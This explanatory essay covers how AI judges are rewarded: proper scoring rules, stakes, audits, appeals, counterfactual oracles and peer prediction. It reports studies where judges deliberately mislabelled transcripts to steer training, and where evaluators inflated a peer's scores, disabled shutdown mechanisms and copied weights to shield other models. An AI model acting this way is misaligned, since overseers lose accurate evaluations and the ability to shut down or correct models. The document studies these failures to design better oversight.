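A judge that only has to name a winner gives the same verdict whether it is 51% or 99% sure. A developer can instead ask the judge for a probability and, if the correct answer later becomes known, score it with a formula called a scoring rule. The rule is proper if a judge gets its highest expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Glenn Brier published the best-known scoring rule in 1950, for weather forecasts.

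### Paying for a probability

Suppose a judge believes that A is right with probability *p* and reports *r*. Let *y* be 1 if A turns out to be right and 0 if B does. Under Brier's quadratic rule the score is −(*r* − *y*)², so the expected score is

−*p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*² = −(*r* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

Both sides multiply out to −*r*² + 2*pr* − *p*. On the right side, the second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero at *r* = *p* and negative everywhere else. With *p* = 0.7, the honest report scores −0.21 on average, a report of 0.5 scores −0.25, and a report of 1 scores −0.30.

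A reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one only encourages the judge to name the likelier side, so the developer never learns *p*, the judge's probability that A is right. Asking for a probability doesn't help if the reward is badly chosen. If the judge reported a probability *r* for A and received *r* when A was right and 1 − *r* when B was, its expected reward would be (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*r*, and a judge that was 51% sure of A would do best to report 100%.

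In the earlier example, annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A judge rewarded only for whether its verdict matches the annotators' choice learns to pick the longer answer every time. Under the quadratic rule, it scores best on average by reporting a 0.6 probability that they chose the longer answer, which reproduces their bias without exaggerating it.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the quadratic rule to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The quadratic rule alone gives a perfect score of 0 to a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, while an honest answer that is 70% likely to be right averages −0.21. They therefore added 1 to the reward for a correct answer. An honest answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*)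 = *p*² on average, so answers that are more likely to be right earn more.

A judge that names a winner and then states its confidence in that choice also needs the extra point for a correct verdict. If the judge believes A is right with probability 0.9, the quadratic rule alone gives "B, 10% sure" the same expected score as "A, 90% sure".

Researchers measure calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several paragraphs, the error was 0.37 after training on right-or-wrong rewards and 0.03 with the quadratic term added. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other datasets, the errors were 0.46 without the term and 0.21 with it, so the improvement only partly carried over. Damani and colleagues trained models to assess their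 own answers, and a model that judges other models' answers may not improve as much.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that badly designed combinations of accuracy and confidence rewards reduce accuracy, mostly on harder questions.

### What a stake does to the report

Suppose the judge also gains *s* × *r*, so that it earns a little more the further it leans towards A. The developer checks a random share *q* of cases and applies the quadratic penalty only to those. The judge's expected reward is

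−*q*[(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] + *sr*

The slope of this in *r* is −2*q*(*r* − *p*) + *s*, which is zero at

*r* = *p* + *s*/(2*q*)

or the judge reports 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

B should win a case with *p* = 0.4. With a stake of *s* = 0.02, the best report is 0.41 if the developer checks every case, so B still wins. If the developer checks only 5% of cases, the best report is 0.4 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.60, and A wins. The verdict flips once the developer checks fewer than 10% of cases.

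The developer can correct for rare checks by multiplying the penalty by 1/*q*. With 5% of cases checked, each penalty is then 20 times as large but is applied a twentieth as often, so *q* cancels out and the best report returns to 0.41. The stake keeps it 0.01 above 0.40. To remove that difference, the developer must take away the stake or subtract *sr* from the judge's reward, and it can subtract *sr* only if it knows *s*.

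A bonus for the verdict itself is more dangerous than a stake that grows smoothly with the report. Suppose the judge earns 0.02 whenever it reports more than 0.5, which makes A the winner. Raising the report by *d* to cross that line lowers the judge's expected score by *qd*², so the judge gains overall whenever *d*² is less than 0.02/*q*. At *p* = 0.4, it has to raise the report by just over 0.1, which lowers its expected score by only about 0.01 even if the developer checks every case.

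| Cases checked | Best report at *p* = 0.4, smooth stake | A wins if *p* is above (smooth stake) | A wins if *p* is above (bonus for the verdict) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 (A always wins) |
| 5%, penalty × 20 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Every verdict that the stake changes goes against B. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of formula for an AI agent that may act alone only if it states high enough confidence. They also prove that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper with a side payment only if the payment is the same for every report. The mayor's salary in *Dugan* was a payment of this kind, because it was the same whether he convicted or acquitted.

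One experiment tested the effect of adding a bonus for confidence above a cutoff to a quadratic score. Qwen-2.5-7B answered each of 100 questions up to 32 times, and only the answer with the highest total reward was kept. This selection stood in for training, and the model's weights did not change. Without the bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the quadratic error. With a large bonus, the error was 41% higher than without one. When the cutoff was 0.7, on questions where the model was too unreliable to deserve that much confidence, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection.

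Language models also respond to a stake they only read about. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents rated their own contributions and a coordinator used the two with the highest ratings. When the prompt described a benefit from being chosen, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 96% of the agents that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating did so. A quadratic penalty cut the rise to 0.070, but 52% still crossed. These agents are closer to parties than to judges because they rated their own work.

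Zhou and colleagues then subtracted the benefit of selection from each agent's pay. In a version where the agents could look up the expected pay for every possible report, 75% crossed the cutoff under the quadratic penalty alone, and 2% did after the subtraction. This worked because the researchers had set the benefit themselves, so they knew its size. If a developer underestimates a real judge's stake, some of the incentive remains and can still change the verdict in close cases.

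### Audits, spot checks and appeals

The 1/*q* correction makes spot checks possible, but it makes the penalties erratic. With 5% of cases checked, a report of 0.41 receives no penalty in 19 cases out of 20. In the other case, the penalty is about 3.4 if B is right and 7.0 if A is. The average penalty is still 0.24, but Zhou and colleagues show that the variance grows in proportion to 1/*q*, so training needs more cases to average out the noise.

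Checks can also reveal a lean if it is large. A bound from Lovén and colleagues implies that about 150 checked cases are enough to detect reports that are 0.20 too high, with a 5% risk of error in either direction. Detecting a lean of 0.01 takes about 60,000 checked cases, so a developer who checks 5% of cases would need 1.2 million verdicts.

The developer's choice of which cases to check also matters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that report which parts of a question influenced their answer. If a developer with a limited budget checks the parts that a model calls important, the model does better by calling nothing important, because noisy measurements give every check some expected penalty. When five commercial models were told the payoffs, changing the audit rule almost always switched them between hiding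 the influences and reporting them truthfully.

A judge faces the same problem if the developer reviews only verdicts for A. Suppose it is 60% sure that A should win. An honest report carries an expected penalty of 0.24, while a report of 0.49 gives B the win and carries no penalty. Even with no stake in the dispute, the judge does best by choosing the side it thinks is less likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report. In this example, a small reserve is not enough by itself. If the developer also checks 5% of verdicts for B, the expected penalty for reporting 0.49 is only 0.013. Dividing each penalty by the chance of a check for that verdict raises this to 0.252, which is more than the 0.24 for an honest report.

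Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that litigants have information about mistakes, and that appeals, which the parties request, use this information at low cost because the higher court hears only some of the cases. Suppose a judge is right in 90% of cases, and losers appeal 80% of wrong verdicts and 10% of right ones. The higher court then hears 17% of all cases, and these include 80% of the mistakes, whereas a random review of the same number of cases would find only 17% of them.

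Appeals also give the judge a stronger incentive than random review does. In the case with *p* = 0.4, suppose the judge receives a penalty of 1 for each reversal and the higher court is always right. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for a verdict for A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for a verdict for B. The correct choice lowers the expected penalty by 0.16, compared with 0.034 under random review of 17% of cases.

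Whether the honest verdict is the best one depends on both parties being equally good at spotting mistakes. If B appeals only 40% of the wrong verdicts against it, the expected penalty for a verdict for A is 0.24, which is lower than the penalty for a verdict for B. Consumers who know less about arbitrators than brokerage firms do may be in B's position, and so may a weak model that can't see why it should have won.

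In a later paper, *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell treats appeals as a threat. If judges can foresee which verdicts would lead to an appeal, they avoid those verdicts, and the higher court rarely has to hear a case. The threat works only in part on an AI judge in training, because its weights change in response to the rewards it actually receives. The developer therefore has to hold real appeals during training, but may need fewer of them later.

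A debater trained to win would appeal every defeat if failed appeals carried no penalty, and its appeals would carry no information about mistakes. The developer can penalize the debater for each failed appeal. When the penalty equals the gain from a reversal, appealing raises the debater's expected reward only if it is more than 50% likely to succeed.

The higher judge can cause a different problem by treating the appeal itself as evidence. Shavell (1996) explains in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* that his model assumes the appeal court considers only what happened at trial, an assumption his critic Edward Schwartz had questioned. A developer can enforce this assumption on an AI judge by mixing appealed cases with randomly chosen ones without labeling them.

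### From the best report to the trained judge

All these results concern the best report. A trained judge may give a different one.

Training under a proper scoring rule only approximately reaches the optimum, which is honest reporting. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, on about 7,000 questions about news events under five strictly proper rules, each of which in theory makes the honest probability the best report. After 200 training steps, calibration error had fallen from 0.110 to 0.043 under a logarithmic rule, 0.057 under the quadratic rule and 0.095 under a rule that puts most weight on forecasts near 50%. Most of the comparison rests on one training run per rule, so the exact ranking could change, but the five models had clearly not all reached the same optimum.

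The quadratic rule also penalizes small departures from the honest report very lightly. A report that is off by 0.1 lowers the expected score by only 0.01, or by 0.0005 if the developer checks 5% of cases without raising the penalty. This gives training little signal to correct the error, even though a shift of 0.1 can flip a close verdict.

The training algorithm can also undo the developer's correction. GRPO, described earlier, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Suppose a judge tries the same case twice and reports 0.40 and 0.42, with the stake of 0.02 and the penalty multiplied by 20. If the developer doesn't check the case, the rewards are 0.0080 and 0.0084, which GRPO converts to advantages of −1 and +1. If the developer checks it and B is right, the penalties are about 3.2 and 3.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The division has cancelled the factor of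 20, so in 19 cases out of 20 training pushes the judge towards A as strongly as the checked case pushes it away. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to keep the scoring rule's incentives on their original scale.

Good calibration on average can hide errors on particular kinds of cases. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* had a low average error but was overconfident on mathematics problems that the policy usually failed. It gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, while the true share was 0.17. An error like this favours a party that brings mostly hard cases.

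A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still ignore the merits. If A is right in 80 of 100 disputes, a judge that always reports a 0.8 probability that A is right is calibrated, and A wins all 100. The quadratic rule gives a better score to a judge that can tell which disputes A should win. But where the judge can't tell, 0.8 is the honest probability and earns the highest expected score, so a proper rule rewards relying on a party's record just as a right-or-wrong reward does.

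A scoring rule rewards a judge only for honestly reporting which label it expects, and more frequent audits don't help if the auditors share the annotators' bias.

The theory also assumes that the judge cares about its score, which may not be true of a trained model. Lovén and colleagues present their model as a description of the incentives in training, not of what an agent thinks when it reports a confidence. They prove that, under certain conditions on how the reports vary, one common training method pushes a calibrated model to inflate its reports for any positive stake, even if the model doesn't know about the stake. When there is a bonus for crossing a cutoff, however, a training method that tries only reports close to the honest one may never find the bonus, so the judge can stay honest even though a dishonest report would earn more reward.

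After training, the judge reports according to habits that scored well on the training cases. These habits may fail on new cases, as the remaining calibration error of 0.21 in the work of Damani and colleagues suggests. Developers can still use audits to catch such mistakes and decide when to retrain the judge.

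## Do AI judges lean when their verdicts have consequences?

Developers often tell a judge how its verdicts will be used, and an AI agent that grades other models may learn this from company files. Researchers have therefore adapted the reward test described earlier so that the prompt includes a gain or loss for the model being judged.

### The same responses with a different note

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested three judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning. They assembled 1,520 responses to questions from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from the general-purpose MT-Bench. The responses were split evenly among good answers, subtly harmful or misleading answers, refusals and openly harmful answers.

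Each judge labelled every response safe or unsafe under four system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the case. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." Each of the other three added a short note that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that such models would be permanently removed from service, or that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users. The three judges made 18,240 judgments in total across the four prompts.

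The researchers expected the threats of retraining and removal to make the judges more lenient, and the prospect of deployment to make them stricter. All three notes made them more lenient on the subtly harmful HarmBench answers:

| Judge | No note | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
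| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

(Share of the subtly harmful answers that the judge labelled unsafe.)

The paper's main result is the fall from 33.1% to 23.3%, which means DeepSeek-R1 missed about 15 more harmful answers out of 150 after reading that high scores would lead to deployment.

### How strong is the evidence?

Gupta and colleagues made 72 comparisons between a note and the baseline, covering each note, judge, type of response and safety benchmark. They report leniency in 58, but they counted no change as leniency. In their full results, the judges became more lenient in 46 comparisons, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10. If the comparisons were independent and both directions equally likely, 46 or more of the 62 changes would still be towards leniency less than once in 10,000 times.

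However, the comparisons are not independent, because all three notes share one baseline. If a judge was unusually strict in the baseline run, all three notes would appear to make it more lenient. Averaging over the notes leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 are lenient, five are strict and two show no change. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lenient slightly less than 1% of the time. Some leniency is therefore probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the original count suggests.

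Most of the leniency also comes from one benchmark. On HarmBench, the judges became more lenient in 30 comparisons and stricter in 3. On WildGuard, they became more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13, but without DeepSeek-V3, the other two judges became more lenient in 6 and stricter in 12. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two benchmarks, but the averages of their full results range from 0.3 to 2.6.

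They did not repeat the baseline to see how many verdicts change on their own. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an identical comparison of two closely matched models changed 21.2% of a judge's verdicts on individual questions. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because most of the changes cancelled out. A judge that labels single answers may be more consistent, but without a repeated baseline, nobody can tell how much of DeepSeek-R1's shift was noise.

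More lenient verdicts were sometimes better. Qwen wrongly labelled 10.0% of the good HarmBench answers unsafe at baseline, but only 7.3% with any of the notes.

### Loyalty or wording?

Across both safety benchmarks, the judges became more lenient by an average of about 1.3 points when the note mentioned permanent removal, 2.2 for retraining and 1.2 for deployment. The similar leniency under a threat and a promise suggests the judges were reacting to having a note at all, which is a simpler explanation than loyalty to a fellow model. If they were protecting the other model, the threat of removal should have had the largest effect. The deployment result does not rule out loyalty, however, since a loyal judge might also want the other model to be deployed.

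Besides stating a consequence, each note began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the judge as taking part in an official evaluation. The baseline prompt mentioned no evaluation. Such wording can itself change verdicts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that more detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 points when judges checked the accuracy of answers. That change was nearly three times the size of the largest HarmBench shift, though it was in the opposite direction and came from a different task. To separate the effect of the consequence from that of the wording, an experimenter would need a note of the same length and tone that mentions no consequence.

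Gupta and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned the consequences in its reasoning. They searched 4,560 reasoning traces for a list of words and phrases and found none. It would be unsurprising for a judge to leave the cue out of its explanation, given what Marioriyad and colleagues found about false dates and authors. But the list included "consequence" and "production", which a judge might easily write when discussing a harmful request, so their complete absence from thousands of traces suggests that the search may have missed some text. The published results for DeepSeek-R1 also cover only about 3,460 of those 4,560 judgments. Even if the search was sound, it covered only one model, and another judge might mention the consequences.

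### Reversing the consequence

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, 2026), Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran an experiment that better separates the two explanations. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction from its operator, the organisation using the model. The instructions concerned experiments designed to distress AI models, or surveillance of citizens. A judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

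In the standard version of the prompt, developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train future models not to behave that way. In the reversed version, they would use transcripts labelled compliant for this training instead. A third version left out the consequence. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls in the standard version, 16.7% in the reversed version and 27.8% in the third. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% in the standard version to 3.3% in the reversed version.

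The standard and reversed prompts both describe a training consequence, so the presence of such a note cannot explain the difference. These judges also discussed the consequence in their reasoning. Several acknowledged that the model had refused, then chose the wrong label because the right one would discourage refusals. The same pattern appeared in longer tasks, where a model audited another model and then labelled it. In the standard version, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong label in all ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. With the consequence reversed, the three models made no such mistakes in 30 runs in total.

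Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. Judges from four other companies gave the wrong label in 1.1–14.4% of calls in the standard version, but nobody had searched for issues likely to sway them. The results therefore show that a stated consequence can change a verdict, but not that Claude models make worse judges than others. They also don't establish that the judges were loyal to the model on trial, because in their reasoning the judges defended a type of behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests.

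Ambiguous instructions made it easier for judges to lean. Some argued that the model had "complied" with Anthropic's guidelines by refusing. When the instructions defined any refusal, even an ethical one, as non-compliant, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7% of calls. But it then returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to give one. Opus 4.8 returned the correct label 92.2% of the time.

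### Evaluators that shield other models from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models a clearer opportunity to protect one another. In the set-up, detailed in the supplement to their follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, an AI agent at a fictional company has to score 20 responses by a second agent. A company policy document requires the second agent to be shut down if its average score is below 80%, and its responses are bad enough to fail. The evaluator has a memory of playing trust games with the second agent, which ended with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody asks the evaluator to prevent the shutdown.

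All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested sometimes protected the other agent. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, to lift the other agent above the threshold (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly instead. The most striking rates come from versions of the task that involve more than judging, so they don't measure how often a judge inflates a score. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted agent in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a trusted agent's weights to another server in up to 97%.

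Shielding is common in these scenarios but not universal. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found effects in the same direction in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when they retested Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a separate experiment with four models, found three patterns: covertly overriding the instructions, refusing on principle and complying fully.

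The replication also replaced the second agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the rate of misbehaviour did not change significantly. This counts against loyalty among AI systems as the explanation and suggests that the models tend to spare anyone a low score would harm. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), Potter's group uses "peer-preservation" only as a label for the behaviour and makes no claim about motives.

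These evaluators were partial as well as inaccurate. They tended to protect an agent more when the trust score was higher, even though the trust games were unrelated to the work being graded.

### When a verdict prevents its own test

A judge can lean even if it cares only about its own score and not about what happens to the model. Suppose a developer withdraws every model that the judge considers unsafe. Nobody then finds out whether those verdicts were correct. Economists and computer scientists call a prediction "performative" when it affects the outcome it is about, and here the verdict affects whether there is any outcome to observe.

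The developer still has to give the judge some score for a withdrawn model, and the choice matters. Suppose the judge reports a probability *r* that a model is safe, and the developer releases the model if *r* is at least 0.9. Each released model eventually turns out to be safe or unsafe, and the judge then gets the quadratic score from the previous section. For a withdrawn model, the judge gets a fixed default score *d*.

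If the judge believes that a model is safe with probability *p*, and *p* is at least 0.9, an honest report earns −*p*(1 − *p*) on average. If *p* is below 0.9, the judge can get the model released only by exaggerating. The cheapest exaggeration is to report exactly 0.9, which earns

−(0.9 − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.8*p* − 0.81

The judge does best to have the model released whenever this average score is higher than *d*.

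| Default score for a withdrawn model | The judge gains from release if *p* is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 (never) |
| −0.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.09 | 0.90 |
| −0.25 | 0.70 |
| −0.50 | 0.39 |

A default of 0 pushes the judge towards "unsafe" in every case, although it may seem fair because the developer has found no mistake to penalise. A judge that is 99% sure a model is safe expects to lose about 0.01 if the developer releases it and nothing if the developer withdraws it. Treating every withdrawn model as if it had proved unsafe has the same effect, because a report of zero then gets a perfect score. If the developer tries to discourage needless withdrawals with a default of −0.50, the judge gains by passing models it considers more likely to be dangerous than safe.

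The right default is −0.09, the average score of an honest judge that is exactly 90% sure. The judge then gains from release only when it is at least 90% sure, as the developer intended. But every report below 0.9 earns the same score, so the judge has no reason to distinguish a model that is 85% likely to be safe from one that is 5% likely.

No default can correct a judge that is honestly mistaken. Suppose 100 models write in an unusual style and 95 of them are safe, but the judge gives each one an 80% chance of being safe. The developer withdraws all 100, and none of the 95 mistakes appears in the judge's record. If the developer then retrains the judge on the models it released, the new data won't correct the error, and the developer will keep withdrawing models with that style.

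### Hiding the consequences

Gupta and colleagues suggest blind evaluation, in which the judge does not learn what its verdict is for. This takes little effort, and in the Claude experiment it cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 27.8%. In the remaining wrong labels that Lynch and colleagues inspected, the judges mostly exploited loopholes in the definition of compliance, and they did not cite the label's likely use as a reason.

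Hiding a consequence is harder when the judge can work it out. Even without the sentence about consequences, the judge could tell from the prompt that it was a classifier in a training pipeline. In the shutdown experiments, the shutdown rule was in the policy document that the evaluator needed for its task. A judge may also have a legitimate use for the information, because a reviewer should require more certainty to approve a model for millions of users than for a small trial. The developer can avoid this problem by asking the judge only for a probability and setting the cutoff separately.

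Developers can also let a judge decline to give a label. When Lynch and colleagues added this option to the standard prompt, with the original definition of compliance, the Claude judges mostly declined. They still gave the wrong label in 4.4–26.7% of calls, and none gave the correct one. The developer gets fewer false labels but loses data on the cases where the judge objects to the consequence.

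None of this helps with withdrawn models. The default score affects a judge through training, so it can make the judge lean even if there is no mention of a consequence in the prompt.

### Scoring verdicts that nobody uses

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a solution for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. His counterfactual oracle is scored only on a randomly chosen share of questions. Nobody reads its answers to those questions until the outcomes are known, so the answers cannot affect the outcomes. For the other questions, people use the answers and the oracle receives a constant reward.

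Applied to the judge above, the developer could draw 5% of the models at random after the judge has reported, keep those reports sealed, and test all of the models in a contained environment. If the constant reward is *c*, the judge's expected reward is

0.05 × [−(*r* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)] + 0.95*c*

The report affects only the first squared term, so the honest report is best for every *p*, including values below 0.9. The developer doesn't have to choose a default score, and a judge that underrates an unusual style will eventually see its mistakes.

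With 1,000 models, the developer must run 50 full tests, including some on models the judge considers dangerous. The other 950 verdicts provide no training signal, so the judge learns slowly. The tests must also be able to detect the kind of harm that "unsafe" refers to. A contained test may miss harm that appears only after months of public use, and no responsible developer would release a suspect model to the public just to score a judge. The method works best when a test takes little effort and does no harm, such as running a program the judge has rejected.

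### Rewarding the decision instead of the forecast

Research on decision scoring rules studies forecasts that determine which action somebody takes. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) defines a scoring rule as proper for a given way of deciding if no other report scores higher on average than the honest one, taking into account the report's effect on the decision. Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that to guarantee strict honesty about every action, the decision-maker must choose at random and give each action some chance of being taken. For the developer, that means occasionally releasing a model that the judge has called unsafe.

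A forecaster who is scored only on predictions about the chosen action also gains by making the outcome easy to predict. Under a logarithmic rule, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.69 for an action whose result is a coin toss and 0.06 for one whose result is 99% certain. The forecaster therefore does better by persuading the decision-maker to take the predictable action, even when the other is more valuable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that zero-sum competition between two or more forecasters can remove this incentive. If each forecaster's score is measured against the others', a predictable action helps them all equally, so none of them gains by steering the decision towards it.

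In their other approach, Chen and colleagues ask the expert only for a recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study experts who recommend an action and predict its outcome. They find that the rules rewarding honesty amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project.

Suppose the developer values the release of a safe model at 1, the release of an unsafe one at −9, and a withdrawal at 0. The expected value of a release is

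*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. If the judge receives 1% of whatever value results, it does best to recommend release in exactly the cases where the developer would want it. The developer never has to test the withdrawn models, because it already knows that a withdrawal is worth 0.

Letting the judge choose how many shares to buy reveals how sure it is, which a fixed share doesn't. If it can buy *x* shares in a release for a total price of *x*²/2, and a share is worth *m* on average, it expects to gain *xm* − *x*²/2, which is highest at *x* = *m*. A judge that is 95% sure buys half a share, because *m* is 0.5, and a judge that is less than 90% sure buys none. The purchase reveals only the expected value, so the judge would buy the same amount for a steady, modest benefit as for a gamble with the same average.

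Shares require the developer to quantify every harm and wait for it to appear. They are also less useful when a judge decides between two parties. The developer then benefits from a correct verdict, so a share of that benefit is just a reward for being right, which again requires knowing the ground truth.

These schemes also assume that the judge has no other interest in the decision. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) drops that assumption and offers scoring rules that compensate an expert for what it would lose by forecasting honestly. Like the subtraction in the previous section, this works only if the developer knows how large the judge's stake is. For the Claude judges, that would mean measuring how much it matters to them whether future models are trained to refuse or obey.

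### Training a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical remedy, Scientist AI, in 2025. They want to build a system that has no preferences about what happens in the world, rather than correct for a judge's preferences. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers could use the system as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

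The proposal directly addresses the problem in the Claude experiment. Those judges were general-purpose assistants trained to behave in certain ways and value certain outcomes, and their reasoning drew on those values when they chose a label. A system trained only to explain data would not have had that training. But it is hard to establish that a powerful predictor lacks goals, because developers can check its behaviour on only a limited number of cases. A system that predicts what a human judge would write could also reproduce the lean without having any goal, because much of the text that language models learn from records people shading their judgments to spare somebody. Bengio and colleagues want their system to estimate what is true instead of imitating what people say, but their 2025 paper set out a research plan and did not test a finished system.

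Even a predictor without goals may stay wrong about the withdrawn models if it learns only from models the developer released, because it gets no training data on the ones it advised against. The developer would still have to test some of the models it had planned to withdraw.

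## Can judges keep one another honest where the right answer is unknown?

Scoring rules, audits and shares in the outcome work only if somebody eventually learns the right answer. For an essay, a piece of advice or a proof too long for anyone to check, that may never happen. Economists faced the same problem with product reviews and opinion surveys, where nobody can verify what a respondent thinks. One of their solutions, peer prediction, pays each respondent according to how well their report helps to predict other people's reports.

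### Paying for reports without an answer key

Rewarding two judges whenever they agree, the obvious approach, can encourage a judge to call an answer sound even when it sees a flaw. Suppose nine answers in ten are sound, and each judge, working separately, classifies an answer correctly 80% of the time. A judge that sees a flaw should expect a second judge to see one only 38% of the time, because most apparent flaws are false alarms. It is therefore more likely to be rewarded if it calls the answer sound.

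In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed turning each report into a forecast of another report. In this example, judges find a flaw in 26% of answers. The forecast probability that the second judge will report a flaw rises to 38% if the first judge reports one and falls to 22% if the first judge calls the answer sound. The developer scores this forecast against the second judge's report with a proper scoring rule. A judge that has found a flaw estimates the same 38% probability, so reporting the flaw gives it the highest expected score. Under the quadratic rule, calling the answer sound would lower its expected score by about 0.03.

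The developer has to know the 38% and the 22% in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, removes this requirement by asking each respondent for an answer and a forecast of how everyone else will answer. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average forecast share. If 30% of judges report a flaw and the average forecast was 20%, each judge who reported it gets log 1.5, or 0.41. Each judge who called the answer sound gets log (0.7/0.8), or −0.13.

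Prelec's method gives the highest scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. This rewards honesty because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do. Respondents also earn a score for accurately predicting how common each answer will be. Prelec's proof assumes a very large group with a shared prior, meaning that its members would all assign the same probabilities before learning anything about the case.

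### A weak model that predicts instead of judging

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, predicts their answers and never says which is best. For each pair of participants, one acts as the source and the other as the target:

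1. The expert reads the question and gives a probability for the target's exact answer.
2. It reads the source's answer too and gives a new probability.
3. The source earns the log of the new probability minus the log of the old one.
4. The expert earns the sum of the two logs.

The expert also sees three earlier questions with the target's answers, to learn how the target tends to respond. For the second prediction, it also sees the source's earlier answers. Participants earn nothing as targets, but they don't know which role they are playing when they answer.

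The same rule can pay AI judges for verdicts. In the example above, suppose the source says "flawed". If the target also says "flawed", the source earns log (0.385/0.26), or 0.39. If the target says "sound", it earns log (0.615/0.74), or −0.18. Averaging over what the target is likely to say gives the source's expected pay:

| What the source found | What it reports | Expected pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
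| A flaw | Flawed | +0.037 |
| A flaw | Sound | −0.036 |
| No flaw | Sound | +0.005 |
| No flaw | Flawed | −0.060 |

Honesty earns a higher reward in both cases, even though a source that has found a flaw expects the target to disagree. A logarithmic scoring rule determines the expert's reward, so the expert also does best by being honest.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Each participant privately holds an answer and can either report it or change it. The theorem proves that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can raise their expected reward by being the only one to depart from it. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected reward. The result follows earlier work by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu.

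The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one answer reduces uncertainty about another. An honest source's expected reward is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which is about 0.013 in the example. Changing the source's answer afterwards cannot add information about the target's answer, so it cannot raise this figure.

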